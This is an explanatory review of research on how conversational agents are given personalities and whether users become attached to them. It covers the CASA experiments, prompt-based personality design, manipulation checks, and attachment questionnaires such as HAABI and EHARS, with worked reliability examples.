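# Personality in Conversational Agents and Users' Attachment to Them

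## What do "personality" and "attachment" mean when one party is a machine?

A conversational agent is a machine that people talk to in ordinary language, by text or voice, such as a website chatbot, a voice assistant like Siri or Alexa, or a talking robot. Designers often give an agent a personality, a recognisable manner that stays much the same from one conversation to the next, partly because they expect people to feel more at ease with it and to come back. Some users come back often and describe the agent as a friend or partner. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether an agent's personality makes it more natural to talk to and whether it makes people attached to it. The terms "personality" and "attachment" both come from the study of living beings and need some adjusting to fit a machine.

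### Scripts and language models

*How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered typed sentences by applying rules of syntax and substitution to them. Other chatbots use rules written by a programmer to match the user's words to a prepared reply. Such an agent's manner is as consistent as its script, but it breaks down when a user types something nobody foresaw. Newer agents mostly run on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage and that writes each reply from scratch. A designer can set the agent's manner with a few lines of instruction, known as a prompt, though *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results can be hard to predict. Experimenters face a similar trade-off. A script gives every participant identical wording, whereas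 a language model can hold a real conversation but won't behave quite the same way with any two participants.

Some of these systems are companions for long, personal conversation, others are assistants for many brief tasks, and others do one narrow job such as customer service, but users do not keep to these categories. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. Of that third, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product built for companionship.

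### Personality without an inner life

Psychologists use "personality" for the fairly stable tendencies in how a person behaves and experiences things. They mostly describe it by traits, which are dimensions on which everyone sits somewhere between two extremes. The best-known set of traits is the Big Five. Below are invented replies that a chatbot might give to a user who wants to take up running after years without exercise.

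| Trait | A person high in it | A chatbot's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | Curious, imaginative, fond of novelty | "Take a street you've never been down each time. You'll end up with your own map of the town." |
| Conscientiousness | Organised and diligent | "Three sessions a week, twenty minutes each. Here they are by date." |
| Extraversion | Seeks company and stimulation | "Oh, brilliant! Is there a running club near you? Tell me everything!" |
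| Agreeableness | Trusting, sympathetic, cooperative | "Starting again after a long gap can feel daunting. Go at whatever pace suits you." |
| Neuroticism | Prone to worry and low mood | "I'm nervous about suggesting this. What if you get hurt?" |

A company would be unlikely to release the chatbot in the last row. Experts Dregger consulted for an earlier study thought neuroticism and openness less relevant to the design of conversational agents. Researchers still disagree about whether human traits, or the questionnaires that measure them, apply to machines.

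Human personality also includes inner experience. If a man is lively at every party but dreads each one, a psychologist counts the dread as part of his personality. With a machine, Dregger and colleagues consider only behaviour, because their theory does not assume that machines are conscious. On this view, an artificial personality is a fairly stable pattern of behaviour in a machine that gives users the impression of an individual character. The pattern and the impression can each occur without the other. Users perceive a personality in systems for which nobody designed one, and they can miss one that was carefully designed. Careful experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the difference the experimenters built in.

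A simple script can be enough to pass such a check. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), 48 people solved a problem with a computer that gave pre-programmed responses. One version used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The other used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both gave the same information. Participants rated the assertive version as more dominant and the hesitant one as more submissive, but saw no reliable difference between them in warmth or competence.

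### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had a general explanation for results like this, which became known as the "computers are social actors" (CASA) hypothesis: people apply social rules to machines they know are machines. The hypothesis concerns automatic reactions and is distinct from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes anthropomorphism as a conscious belief.

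The classic test of whether people are polite to computers dates from 1994. It relied on the fact that anyone who asks "how did I do?" in person gets a kinder answer than a third party who asks on their behalf. A desktop computer presented students with twenty facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room. The computer had no face or voice, and its text never used the word "I". Students who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, against 4.5 from those who had moved to the other room, apparently out of politeness to the computer.

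Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it is ordinary. Two other explanations are possible. The original groups were tiny, so the difference between them may have been luck. Or, as Heyselaar acknowledges, participants today may assume that any two computers share data over a network, and so might have been polite in both rooms. The failure to replicate the result with a plain desktop computer also doesn't settle much about chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current agents adapt to the user and remember past conversations.

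*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt either with an agent or with a human who did the task equally well. People trusted the agents about as much as the humans, told them as much about themselves and were as satisfied with the exchange. But they were less generous towards agents, for instance in games about sharing money, found them less likeable and had less sense of social presence, the feeling of being with another social being during a conversation. These results suggest that people extend much of their ordinary social behaviour to machines but less of their moral concern, so the claim that people treat machines just as they treat people is too strong. The review covers studies found up to February 2024, so it provides little evidence about the latest companion chatbots.

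### Attachment

Attachment theory began with the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby and the American developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who studied the ties between infants and their caregivers. Mikulincer and Shaver (2023), in *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research*, describe the core idea as an inborn system that works towards a feeling of security, correcting itself as a thermostat does. When danger, illness, fatigue or a familiar person's absence makes the child feel less secure, the system drives the child towards the caregiver. Once the child feels safe, the drive subsides and play resumes.

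A bond of this kind has four functions, and a toddler in a park can show all of them. She keeps her father in sight and follows him if he moves (proximity maintenance). She cries if he disappears (separation distress). When a dog barks, she runs to him and calms down (safe haven). Because he is there, she dares to try the big climbing frame (secure base). People tend to overlook this last function. Mikulincer and Shaver stress that a working attachment comforts the person and then helps them go off and do things alone, so the system isn't meant to produce continual clinging.

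Bowlby thought that the attachment system operates throughout life, and some evidence supports this. In experiments that Mikulincer and Shaver describe, very brief exposure to a word such as "illness" or "failure" made adults quicker to recognise the names of people they had earlier listed as sources of safety, but not the names of other relatives.

Ainsworth made that selectivity central to the definition in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). An affectional bond is a long-lasting tie to a partner whom nobody else can replace, with a wish for closeness and distress at unexplained separation. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also looks to the partner for security, comfort, and the confidence to turn to other things. Even a mother's intense love for her baby is not normally an attachment in this sense, because she does not normally draw her own security from the baby.

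The theory does not require the partner to be human. Mikulincer and Shaver include pets and God among the figures people turn to. Researchers disagree about whether conversational agents belong on that list. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) sees all four attachment functions in users of companion apps. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) object that researchers studying human–robot ties have seldom run the tests that would establish attachment.

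### Attachment and its neighbours

Studies use several other words for what users feel, often loosely. For example, Colin, an imaginary 58-year-old bus driver, lives alone and talks most evenings to an agent he has named Skipper.

Colin could like Skipper without being attached to it. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and he could rate Skipper 90 out of 100 and not care if the company replaced it with another cheerful chatbot. He could also have a strong sense of social presence, the feeling that someone is there, which fades when he closes the app. Even an agent he dislikes, such as a pushy one that keeps changing the subject, can have this presence. Anthropomorphism concerns what he believes. He might think Skipper gets bored while he is at work and find the idea mildly funny, or he might be certain that it feels nothing and still miss it badly.

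A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a figure that does not return it. Colin has one with a radio presenter who has never heard of him, and he could have one with Skipper if he followed its made-up life story the way he follows a soap opera. Kirk and colleagues use the term for bonds with AI in general. It fits imperfectly because a chatbot answers its user, while a celebrity mostly does not. De Freitas thinks this difference strengthens the pull of companion apps. Companionship involves less feeling and more habit. Khan and Blagrove quote a recent review that defines it as a coordinated connection with a machine that develops over time, feels good and exists for its own sake. A nightly crossword with Skipper would count, even if Colin forgets about it on holiday.

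Emotional dependence is relying on the agent for emotional support so much that the user finds it hard to give up. Suppose that after a row with his daughter Colin cannot sleep until he has typed the whole thing out, but any chatbot would do. He depends on the activity and has no bond with Skipper. Kirk and colleagues connect dependence with a gap between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. Colin might enjoy his evenings less each month and crave them more. Addiction is the rare and severe case in which the craving damages health or livelihood. If he chats until four in the morning and turns up unfit to drive, he has a serious problem, whether or not he is fond of Skipper.

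Suppose that a letter from the hospital frightens him. He turns to Skipper and wouldn't accept another chatbot in its place. He grows calmer, and in the morning he feels steady enough to ring the clinic and tell his daughter. When the company announces that it is closing the service, he grieves. This is attachment, even though he might rate the conversations at 60 out of 100.

### Reading the experiments

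If people with a warm chatbot are fonder of it than people with a curt one, the warmth may be the cause, or affectionate people may have chosen warm chatbots. Random assignment removes that choice, so in a large study the groups should be alike in everything except the chatbot they get. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking agent invites a bond by showing feelings, disclosing things about itself or expressing interest in the user. The researchers also assigned the topic, which was either personal and emotional matters or, as a control, debates about UK policy.

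If an experimenter compares only a warm agent with a cold one, a difference between them could mean that warmth attracts people or that coldness repels them. To find out which, the experimenter needs a control group that uses a neutral agent. Dregger and colleagues criticize earlier personality experiments for not including one.

Some experiments have different groups of people use different agents, as Heyselaar did with 74 participants on one computer and 58 on the other. Others have each person try every agent. This takes fewer participants, because someone who rates everything highly does so for all the agents, which doesn't affect the comparison. But the first agent affects people's impression of the next, and participants who see both versions can guess what the experimenters hope to find. Results can also change over time. Heyselaar cites robot tutors from which children at first learned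 more than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks.

Results are often given as points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, here from 5.35 to 9.45. Roughly, the interval contains the true differences that fit the data well. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would include the true value. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. That is compatible with a small gain, a small loss or no difference, but it rules out a large effect.

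When studies use different scales, reviewers divide each difference by the spread of the scores to get a common unit. Zhou and colleagues use Hedges' g, on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Across nine studies, they found that people had less of a sense of being with someone (social presence) when they interacted with an agent than with a human. The difference was −0.28, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.05, so it could be medium or close to zero.

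## How is an agent given a personality, and do users notice it?

People infer personality from behaviour, whether in a person or a machine. *Conversational Agents with Personality* (Völkel, 2022) applies a psychological model of this process to machines. If a voice assistant speaks at 210 words a minute, one listener might hear fast talking and conclude that the assistant is lively. Another might not notice the speed, or might conclude that the assistant is nervous. The designer controls the speech rate but not how listeners perceive it.

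Designers give a text-based agent a personality mainly through wording. They can write every reply in advance, add particular cues to the replies, or instruct a language model to respond in a certain manner.

### Hand-written dialogue

Writers usually start from a description of a character. According to Völkel, Google's guide for developers suggests picking four to six adjectives for an assistant and then writing sample dialogues to fit them. Writers have to work out which adjectives matter and what behaviour would convey them. Two writers can agree on "friendly" and "smart" and still disagree about how much the assistant should talk, so the assistant may be chatty about the weather and curt when the user sets an alarm.

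Völkel and co-workers tried a method for teams that cannot afford professional scriptwriters. Amateur actors sketched, performed and discussed conversations between a driver and an in-car assistant until they had versions with a low, a fairly high and a high level for each of two traits, how entertaining the assistant was and how confrontational it was. Ratings from 156 people who listened to recordings matched the intended order, but the highest level came across less strongly than the designers had hoped.

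### Cues in the wording

A cue is a feature of a message that a designer can add or remove, such as an apology, a joke, an emoji or a formal turn of phrase. Many cues come from research on how people's traits show in their language. Extraverts, for instance, use more words, and agreeable people use more positive emotion words. To see whether emoji work the same way, Völkel and co-workers asked 646 people which ones they would add to everyday text messages. People high in agreeableness, extraversion or neuroticism were more likely to add hearts, and people high in openness were less likely to.

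Cues that convey personality in people do not always have the same effect when a chatbot uses them. In one of Völkel's experiments, 30 people tried three film-recommending chatbots and perceived three distinct levels of agreeableness, although even the middle one seemed fairly agreeable. In another, 34 people used three stress-tracking chatbots on their own phones for four days each. They recognised the extraverted one but did not see the "introverted" one as introverted. The task may partly explain this, since messaging someone every day to ask how they are is not typical introverted behaviour.

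Very small cues can be enough to change an impression, as Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) found in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*. They showed 168 people nine short posts, each with a reply supposedly from a bot. In one post, a user complained about a noisy graphics card. One group saw a plain reply explaining that some cards whine under heavy load and that this is harmless. A second group saw the same explanation after "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that." A third saw it after the complaint repeated as a question, and a fourth saw both additions. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were as follows.

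| Perceived trait | Plain reply | With sympathy | With the repeated complaint | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 3.95 | 3.41 | 4.26 |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Neuroticism | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Warmth | 2.29 | 3.84 | 2.63 | 3.57 |

Sympathetic openings made the bot seem warmer and more agreeable, but also more extraverted and a little more neurotic. Used alone, repeating the complaint reliably changed only neuroticism, but combined with sympathy it eliminated the gain in agreeableness. Heppner and colleagues suspect that the repetition sounded mechanical. A designer therefore cannot adjust each trait separately with its own cue. None of the additions affected how competent or trustworthy the bot seemed. However, the participants only read the replies, and might have judged the bot differently if they had needed its help.

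### Instructions to a language model

A developer can give an agent a personality by changing the language model itself, either by training it further on text labelled for personality or, as Kirk and colleagues did, by altering its internal activations. Writing a prompt takes far fewer resources. Dregger and colleagues used a method from Jiang and colleagues, in which the prompt names the trait, lists adjectives that go with it and briefly describes someone who has it. The prompt also describes the task. In the invented example below, a user who loved *Titanic* asks for a romance under two hours long.

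| | Friendly humour | Aggressive humour |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | "You have a friendly sense of humour." | "You have an aggressive sense of humour." |
| Adjectives | Playful, good-natured, forgiving | Sarcastic, teasing, blunt |
| Portrait | "You joke to put people at ease, never at their expense." | "You make fun of people's taste and don't mind if it stings." |
| Possible reply | "Try *Brief Encounter*. You'll need just as many tissues, but it's only 86 minutes and nobody has to get in the water." | "You needed three hours to find out that the ship sinks? Try *Brief Encounter*. It's 86 minutes, so even you might keep up." |

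Both replies recommend the same film, so any difference in how people rate them should come from the agents' manner. In a live conversation, though, the agents might also recommend different films.

For another experiment, Dregger and colleagues adapted personality infusion, a method that Kovačević and colleagues had developed and tested with users. The adapted prompt specified how strongly the chatbot should express artificiality, listed adjectives for each aspect of that trait and included a sample message. The chatbot's job was to help people spot fraudulent emails. In the sample message for the most artificial version, the chatbot said in German that it had detected a human and was calculating its answer, then gave the answer as "Hello". The sample for the least artificial version opened with a casual "Hey", a smiley and an offer to look at the email together.

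### Checking what users perceived

Instructing an agent to be funny does not guarantee that users will find it funny, or even notice its jokes. Experimenters test this with a manipulation check, in which participants describe the agent in their own words, rate it on a list of statements, or both. They then compare the answers from people who used different versions. Ratings are easier to compare, but free descriptions can reveal qualities that the experimenters did not think to ask about. In Völkel's stress-tracking experiment, people described the average version as "robotic" and "unnatural", qualities that human personality tests do not cover.

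A good check also measures traits that the experimenter did not intend to change, and includes an agent with no added personality for comparison. Dregger and colleagues did both in an experiment with a film adviser that ran on the language model GPT-4o. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One made jokes at the user's expense, one made friendly jokes, one made jokes about itself, one was serious, and the control had no personality instruction. After the researchers excluded people who had chatted too briefly, 172 participants remained, with 31 to 39 per version. These are the average ratings for each kind of humour, where a higher number means that people perceived more of it.

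| Version of the adviser | Aggressive humour | Friendly humour | Self-defeating humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.64 |
| Friendly | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Self-defeating | 2.25 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Serious | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| No instruction | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.35 |

People easily recognised aggressive humour. They rated the aggressive adviser 4.00 for it and no other version above 2.29. Which version people used accounted for 61% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 35% for ratings of friendly humour and 26% for self-defeating humour.

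Users did not clearly distinguish the other two kinds of humour. People who used the self-defeating adviser rated its humour as equally friendly and self-defeating, and those who used the friendly adviser saw no reliable difference between the two kinds either. The friendly adviser also did not score reliably higher for friendly humour than the aggressive one did. Dregger and colleagues count the manipulation as a success because each version received its highest rating for the intended style, but this is a lenient standard. To attribute an effect to friendly humour, an experimenter also needs users to rate the friendly version as friendlier than the others, which they did not reliably do. The aggressive version, which also left people less satisfied, is a much safer basis for conclusions.

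The control version of GPT-4o, which was given no instruction, seemed about as serious as the version told to be serious. The researchers found something similar when 88 people watched a short video of a customer returning a parcel with a chatbot's help. Viewers easily recognised the version with poor service, but they rated GPT-4o's own replies about as highly as those designed to show excellent service. They could tell medium from excellent service on only one of four measures.

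In the experiment on fraudulent emails, 135 people rated the most artificial chatbot as more machine-like (4.06) than the others (2.30 to 2.88). The prompt also told it to be monotonous, but people found all the versions about equally monotonous, perhaps because each had to work through the same fixed list of questions about the email. Across the three experiments, participants noticed exaggerated traits better than subtle differences in a trait. Dregger and colleagues found medium levels hard to produce, partly because the model overdid whatever they asked for and put a joke into nearly every reply.

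### Why human personality tests fit machines badly

The quality of ratings depends on the questions asked, and many experimenters use questions designed for people. Some make little sense for a chatbot, such as whether a film adviser keeps its room "neat and tidy". A deeper problem is that the traits themselves may not suit machines.

Psychologists look for traits with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. If people who rate an agent as polite also tend to rate it as understanding, the two questions probably reflect one underlying factor. Psychologists also calculate reliability, which is higher when people answer questions about the same trait consistently. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

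Dregger and colleagues included a short version of a standard Big Five test in the email experiment. Its reliability was 0.25 for extraversion and no higher than 0.53 for any trait. The answers did not form the five expected factors, and one factor mixed questions about extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. Some of this disorder could be due to chance, since there were only 135 participants, but Heppner and colleagues had similar trouble with a different short test, which had a reliability of 0.40 for agreeableness.

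Rewording the questions may not help. Dregger and colleagues cite Zierahn and colleagues (2026), who tested Big Five questionnaires adapted for language models. The questions suited the models well, but the answers still did not sort into five traits. The study also relied on models' descriptions of themselves, which is a doubtful method. Contreras (2026), whom Dregger and colleagues also cite, found that such descriptions mostly failed to predict how human observers judged the models' behaviour, so they are no substitute for asking users.

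Dregger and colleagues propose an alternative, the Artificial Personality Model, which combines human traits with traits specific to machines. The model began with seven traits: extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the Big Five, humour and honesty from other research on people, and artificiality and serviceability from research on voice assistants. The researchers wrote the Artificial Personality Questionnaire to measure these traits through statements about behaviour, such as "The system hardly varies its tone."

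The answers only partly supported the model. Extraversion did not form its own factor in either experiment that produced a usable result, and the questions about positive energy grouped with agreeableness instead. Honesty partly appeared in the email experiment but not in the film one, while conscientiousness showed the reverse pattern. Both experiments also produced an unplanned factor, made up of questions about manipulating and controlling the user, which the researchers named Machiavellianism. Together with agreeableness, humour, artificiality and service, which also appeared both times, it forms the core of the revised model. However, the samples were small and highly educated, and nobody has yet confirmed the structure with new participants.

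### Traits found by starting from machines

A different approach is to collect the words people use about machines and look for structure in them. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, followed the method that had produced the Big Five. The method assumes that the differences people care about end up as words in their language. They gathered adjectives from a survey, a laboratory study and 30,000 online reviews of voice assistants, and added an established list for describing people. Removing synonyms and unsuitable words left 349. In an online survey, 744 people rated Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant on each adjective, and the ratings formed ten factors.

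| Dimension | Some of its adjectives | Nearest human trait |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | Abusive, deceitful, manipulative | Low agreeableness |
| Dysfunctional | Lazy, moody, inoperable | None |
| Serviceable | Informative, thorough, user-friendly | Conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | Nervous, grumpy, temperamental | Neuroticism, in part |
| Approachable | Gentle, respectful, calm | Agreeableness |
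| Social-Entertaining | Humorous, chatty, enthusiastic | Extraversion, in part |
| Social-Inclined | Kind, willing, patient | Agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | Diplomatic, discreet, meticulous | Agreeableness |
| Self-Conscious | Assertive, creative, independent | Openness and extraversion, in part |
| Artificial | Robotic, fake, monotonous | None |

Völkel and colleagues themselves make the links to agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, except for Confrontational. The other links are inferred from the adjectives. If these are right, they help explain why extraversion keeps splitting into separate factors. In people, being chatty tends to go with being assertive, but in voice assistants these qualities fell into different factors. Dregger and colleagues found something similar with chatbots. They suggest this is because machines seldom start a conversation and users do not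 want a machine with its own agenda.

Both studies also found that users judge a machine's personality partly by how well it works. The older model includes both "thorough" and "user-friendly", and the newer one includes helpful service as a trait. Someone who calls an assistant unreliable may mean that it seems careless or that it keeps crashing.

Ten dimensions may be too many. The Confrontational and Unstable ratings were strongly correlated (0.64), so both may partly reflect how annoyed people were. Dregger and colleagues also object that three of the ten are close to agreeableness. Völkel and colleagues regard their set as a starting point. Their factors explained 49% of the variation in the ratings, and they studied only voice assistants of around 2020, which mostly carried out short commands. Studying companion chatbots that remember their users might well produce a different set.

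### Experiments without a check

According to Dregger and colleagues, researchers often design a personality without measuring whether users perceive it. With random assignment, such experiments can still show that a difference between the versions caused a preference, but not that the intended trait was responsible. For example, adding sympathy to the graphics-card reply to make the bot more agreeable would also have made it seem more extraverted. If extraversion caused an effect, a researcher might have wrongly attributed the effect to agreeableness.

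Finding no difference is harder to interpret. Suppose Völkel had asked only which stress-tracking chatbot people liked, and they had liked the introverted and average versions equally. This would not show that people don't mind introversion in a chatbot, because the participants did not perceive the introverted version as introverted.

Experiments that check with a human personality test are more informative, but the trait may still be misnamed. An unreliable test adds noise that can hide a real difference, so a check might fail because of the test. If a clear difference appears despite the noise, people probably did perceive the versions differently. Heppner and colleagues' sympathetic bot scored almost a point higher than the plain one on the unreliable agreeableness scale. The same participants rated it about one and a half points higher on warmth, using a scale with a reliability of 0.81.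 "Warmer" is probably a better description of what they noticed than "more agreeable".

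## Do questionnaires measure attachment to an agent?

Researchers can misname what users feel as easily as what they perceive. If Colin, the bus driver who talks to a chatbot named Skipper, agrees that he "feels attached" to it, he might mean that he would grieve if he lost it, that he enjoys it, or only that he is used to having it around. Researchers try to reduce this ambiguity with a scale, a set of statements (called items) that people rate, for example from 1 for "completely disagree" to 5 for "completely agree". A person's score is the average of their ratings. A scale has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its title names. No single number measures construct validity, so researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence.

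### From interviews to a questionnaire

The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) is a good example of how researchers build a scale. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) started from users' own accounts because most earlier scales had started from theories about human relationships. They interviewed 52 Chinese-speaking adults who confided in an AI or saw it as a friend or partner. Forty-five were women, and 35 described the relationship as romantic. The interviews lasted about half an hour and included questions such as how people would feel if the AI lost their whole chat history and no longer knew them.

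The team marked 477 relevant passages in the transcripts, sorted them into 48 themes, and grouped these into six sub-dimensions. Two concerned beliefs: that the AI has a mind of its own, and that it is a friend, partner or relative. Two concerned feelings: relying on the AI emotionally, and treating it as if it had feelings to look after. The last two concerned behaviour: seeking the AI out, and romance. Another team might have sorted the passages differently. As a partial check, two members independently recoded six transcripts, with consistency ranging from 72% to 83%.

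The researchers then turned participants' phrases into 51 items, and three experts rated each one for relevance and clarity. A single objection lowered an item's approval to 0.67, below the cut-off of 0.78, so any expert could get an item reconsidered. One expert pointed out that "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" could refer either to the AI's sincerity or to the relationship. The team reworded it to stress sincerity, although the English version in the final scale is almost the same as the one the expert questioned. They dropped two other items, which left 49.

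Next, 673 Chinese users rated the items. The researchers determined the scale's structure using the 474 who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative, whom they randomly split in half. They ran a factor analysis on the first half and removed items that fitted no group well or fitted more than one, until 20 items remained in four groups of five. The links to attachment functions in this table are inferred from the items.

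| Factor | Two of its items, paraphrased | Attachment function |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | The AI sincerely cares about me. Our bond goes both ways. | None |
| Separation anxiety | I'd be heartbroken if an update made the AI forget me. Its disappearance would feel like losing someone important. | Separation distress |
| Emotional investment | When I'm upset, I tell the AI. When the AI seems upset, I comfort it. | Safe haven and proximity maintenance, in part |
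| Romantic intimacy | The AI and I have had moments such as a declaration of love. I imagine it appearing in my real life. | None |

Factor analysis can pick up accidental patterns, so the team used the second half of the sample for a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers state in advance which items belong together and test how closely that model reproduces the correlations in new data. On a common measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, the four-factor model reached 0.92 and a single-factor model 0.83. The four factors therefore measure more than one feeling, but they overlap a good deal, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.81.

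The researchers may have weakened the scale by removing all the reversed items, where agreement indicated weaker attachment. One such item stated that the AI is ultimately just a program. Researchers include reversed items partly to catch people who agree with everything. Here those items formed a group of their own, which suggests that people were reacting to the direction of the wording. In the final version, agreement always raises the score, so a habit of agreeing can look like a strong bond.

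### What reliability shows

The usual measure of a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

An item's variance measures how widely people's answers to it spread. The covariance of two items measures how much people's answers to them rise and fall together.

Suppose a scale has three items, each with a variance of 1, and each pair has a covariance of 0.5. The item variances add up to 3. The variance of the total score is this sum plus twice the sum of the three covariances, or 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. If the items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 3 and alpha would be 0. If each person gave the same answer to all three items, the total would have a variance of 9 and alpha would be 1.

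HAABI's alpha is 0.905 for the whole scale and between 0.76 and 0.82 for the four factors. The whole-scale figure is high partly because alpha rises with the number of items as well as with the correlation between them. If all the items have the same variance, 20 of them reach 0.905 with an average correlation of about 0.32. Three items with that average correlation would have an alpha of 0.59.

A high alpha also doesn't show what the items measure. Suppose someone publishes a "chatbot attachment scale" with three items: "I enjoy our chats", "Talking to it is fun" and "Our chats are a pleasure". Each person would give almost the same answer to all three. If the items correlated at 0.8 with each other, alpha would be 0.92, but the scale would measure liking, not attachment.

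Alpha also does not show that the items measure only one thing. Suppose the same researcher adds three items about distress at losing the chatbot. These also correlate at 0.8 with one another, but only at 0.2 with the items about enjoyment. Alpha for all six is still 0.825, although enjoyment scores and distress scores correlate at only 0.23. A single score for the whole scale could then be the same for someone who enjoys the chats but would not miss them much and someone who takes little pleasure in them but dreads losing them.

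### Comparing the scores with something else

Researchers test what a scale measures partly by checking whether its scores correlate with measures of similar things, a property psychologists call convergent validity. People with high HAABI scores also tended to score high on a measure of anxious attachment to AI (a correlation of 0.54) and low on one of keeping their distance from it (−0.38). Chen and colleagues say those ratings run from 1 to 5 but report an average anxiety score of 5.37, so they must have made a mistake. If everyone actually used a longer scale, the correlations would be the same.

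HAABI scores were also more closely related to the share of a person's AI conversations that were emotional (0.44) than to daily time spent with the AI (0.27), which suggests that the scale measures more than heavy use.

A second test compares groups that should score differently. People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. These differences are very large, but people sorted themselves into the groups in the same survey. Someone who has just described a chatbot as a romantic partner is very likely to agree that the bond is mutual. The result shows that people answered consistently, but it would have been more persuasive if the groups had differed in something the researchers could observe.

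A scale should also measure attachment separately from related concepts. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a 2026 paper on AI companions, argues that a valid analysis has to distinguish how human an AI seems, how satisfying the conversations are and whether the user's reliance has got out of control. HAABI combines how human the AI seems with the bond itself, because one item concerns whether the AI has some consciousness. A devoted user who is sure the AI feels nothing therefore gets a lower score than an equally devoted user who thinks it is conscious.

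Chen and colleagues write about "affective bonding" and treat attachment as a related idea, without claiming that HAABI measures attachment in the strict sense. This is sensible given the items. Five concern distress at separation or rejection, but only one is clearly about turning to the AI for comfort, and none is about gaining confidence from the AI to do other things. The comfort item also fits the rest of the scale least well. The four factors explain 24% of the variation in answers to it, but the researchers kept it because confiding is central to their idea of a bond. Two other items are about comforting the AI, which is not a sign of attachment under Ainsworth's definition.

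HAABI would also be awkward to use in an experiment on whether an agent's personality makes people attached to it. Chen and colleagues derived its structure from people who already had a bond with an agent, and whose scores averaged 4.05 out of 5. Participants who have just met an agent would mostly score near the bottom, where the scale might not detect small changes in how they feel. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with people who use AI only as a tool. They also surveyed everyone just once, so nobody yet knows whether a high score lasts, as an attachment should.

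### Scales from human relationships

Other researchers adapt a scale made for human couples. Yang and Oshio (2025) did this in the Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). Like many attachment questionnaires for adults, it covers two forms of insecurity, anxiety and avoidance. Chen and colleagues used a seven-item version, with four items for anxiety (such as often wanting the AI to express closeness and commitment) and three for avoidance (such as preferring to keep the AI at a distance). *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper on emotional ties to AI, describes anxiety towards AI as a need for reassurance and a fear of inadequate responses, and avoidance as discomfort with closeness.

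Such items make sense in a marriage because the relationship exists and they only need to measure how secure each partner feels. With a chatbot, there may be no relationship to measure. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to fix spreadsheets doesn't want it to declare its commitment to her and may readily agree that she prefers to keep her distance. From a wife, these answers might indicate avoidant attachment, but from this user they probably mean that she isn't attached to ChatGPT at all. EHARS could help describe how people relate to an agent they are already attached to, but it cannot establish that they are attached.

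Chen and colleagues describe two "attachment" scales that cover quite different things. The scale by Hu and colleagues (2025) covers all four attachment functions, while the AI Attachment Scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) covers emotional closeness, using AI as a substitute for people, and "normative regard". A study using one scale may therefore report a finding about attachment to AI that does not hold on the other.

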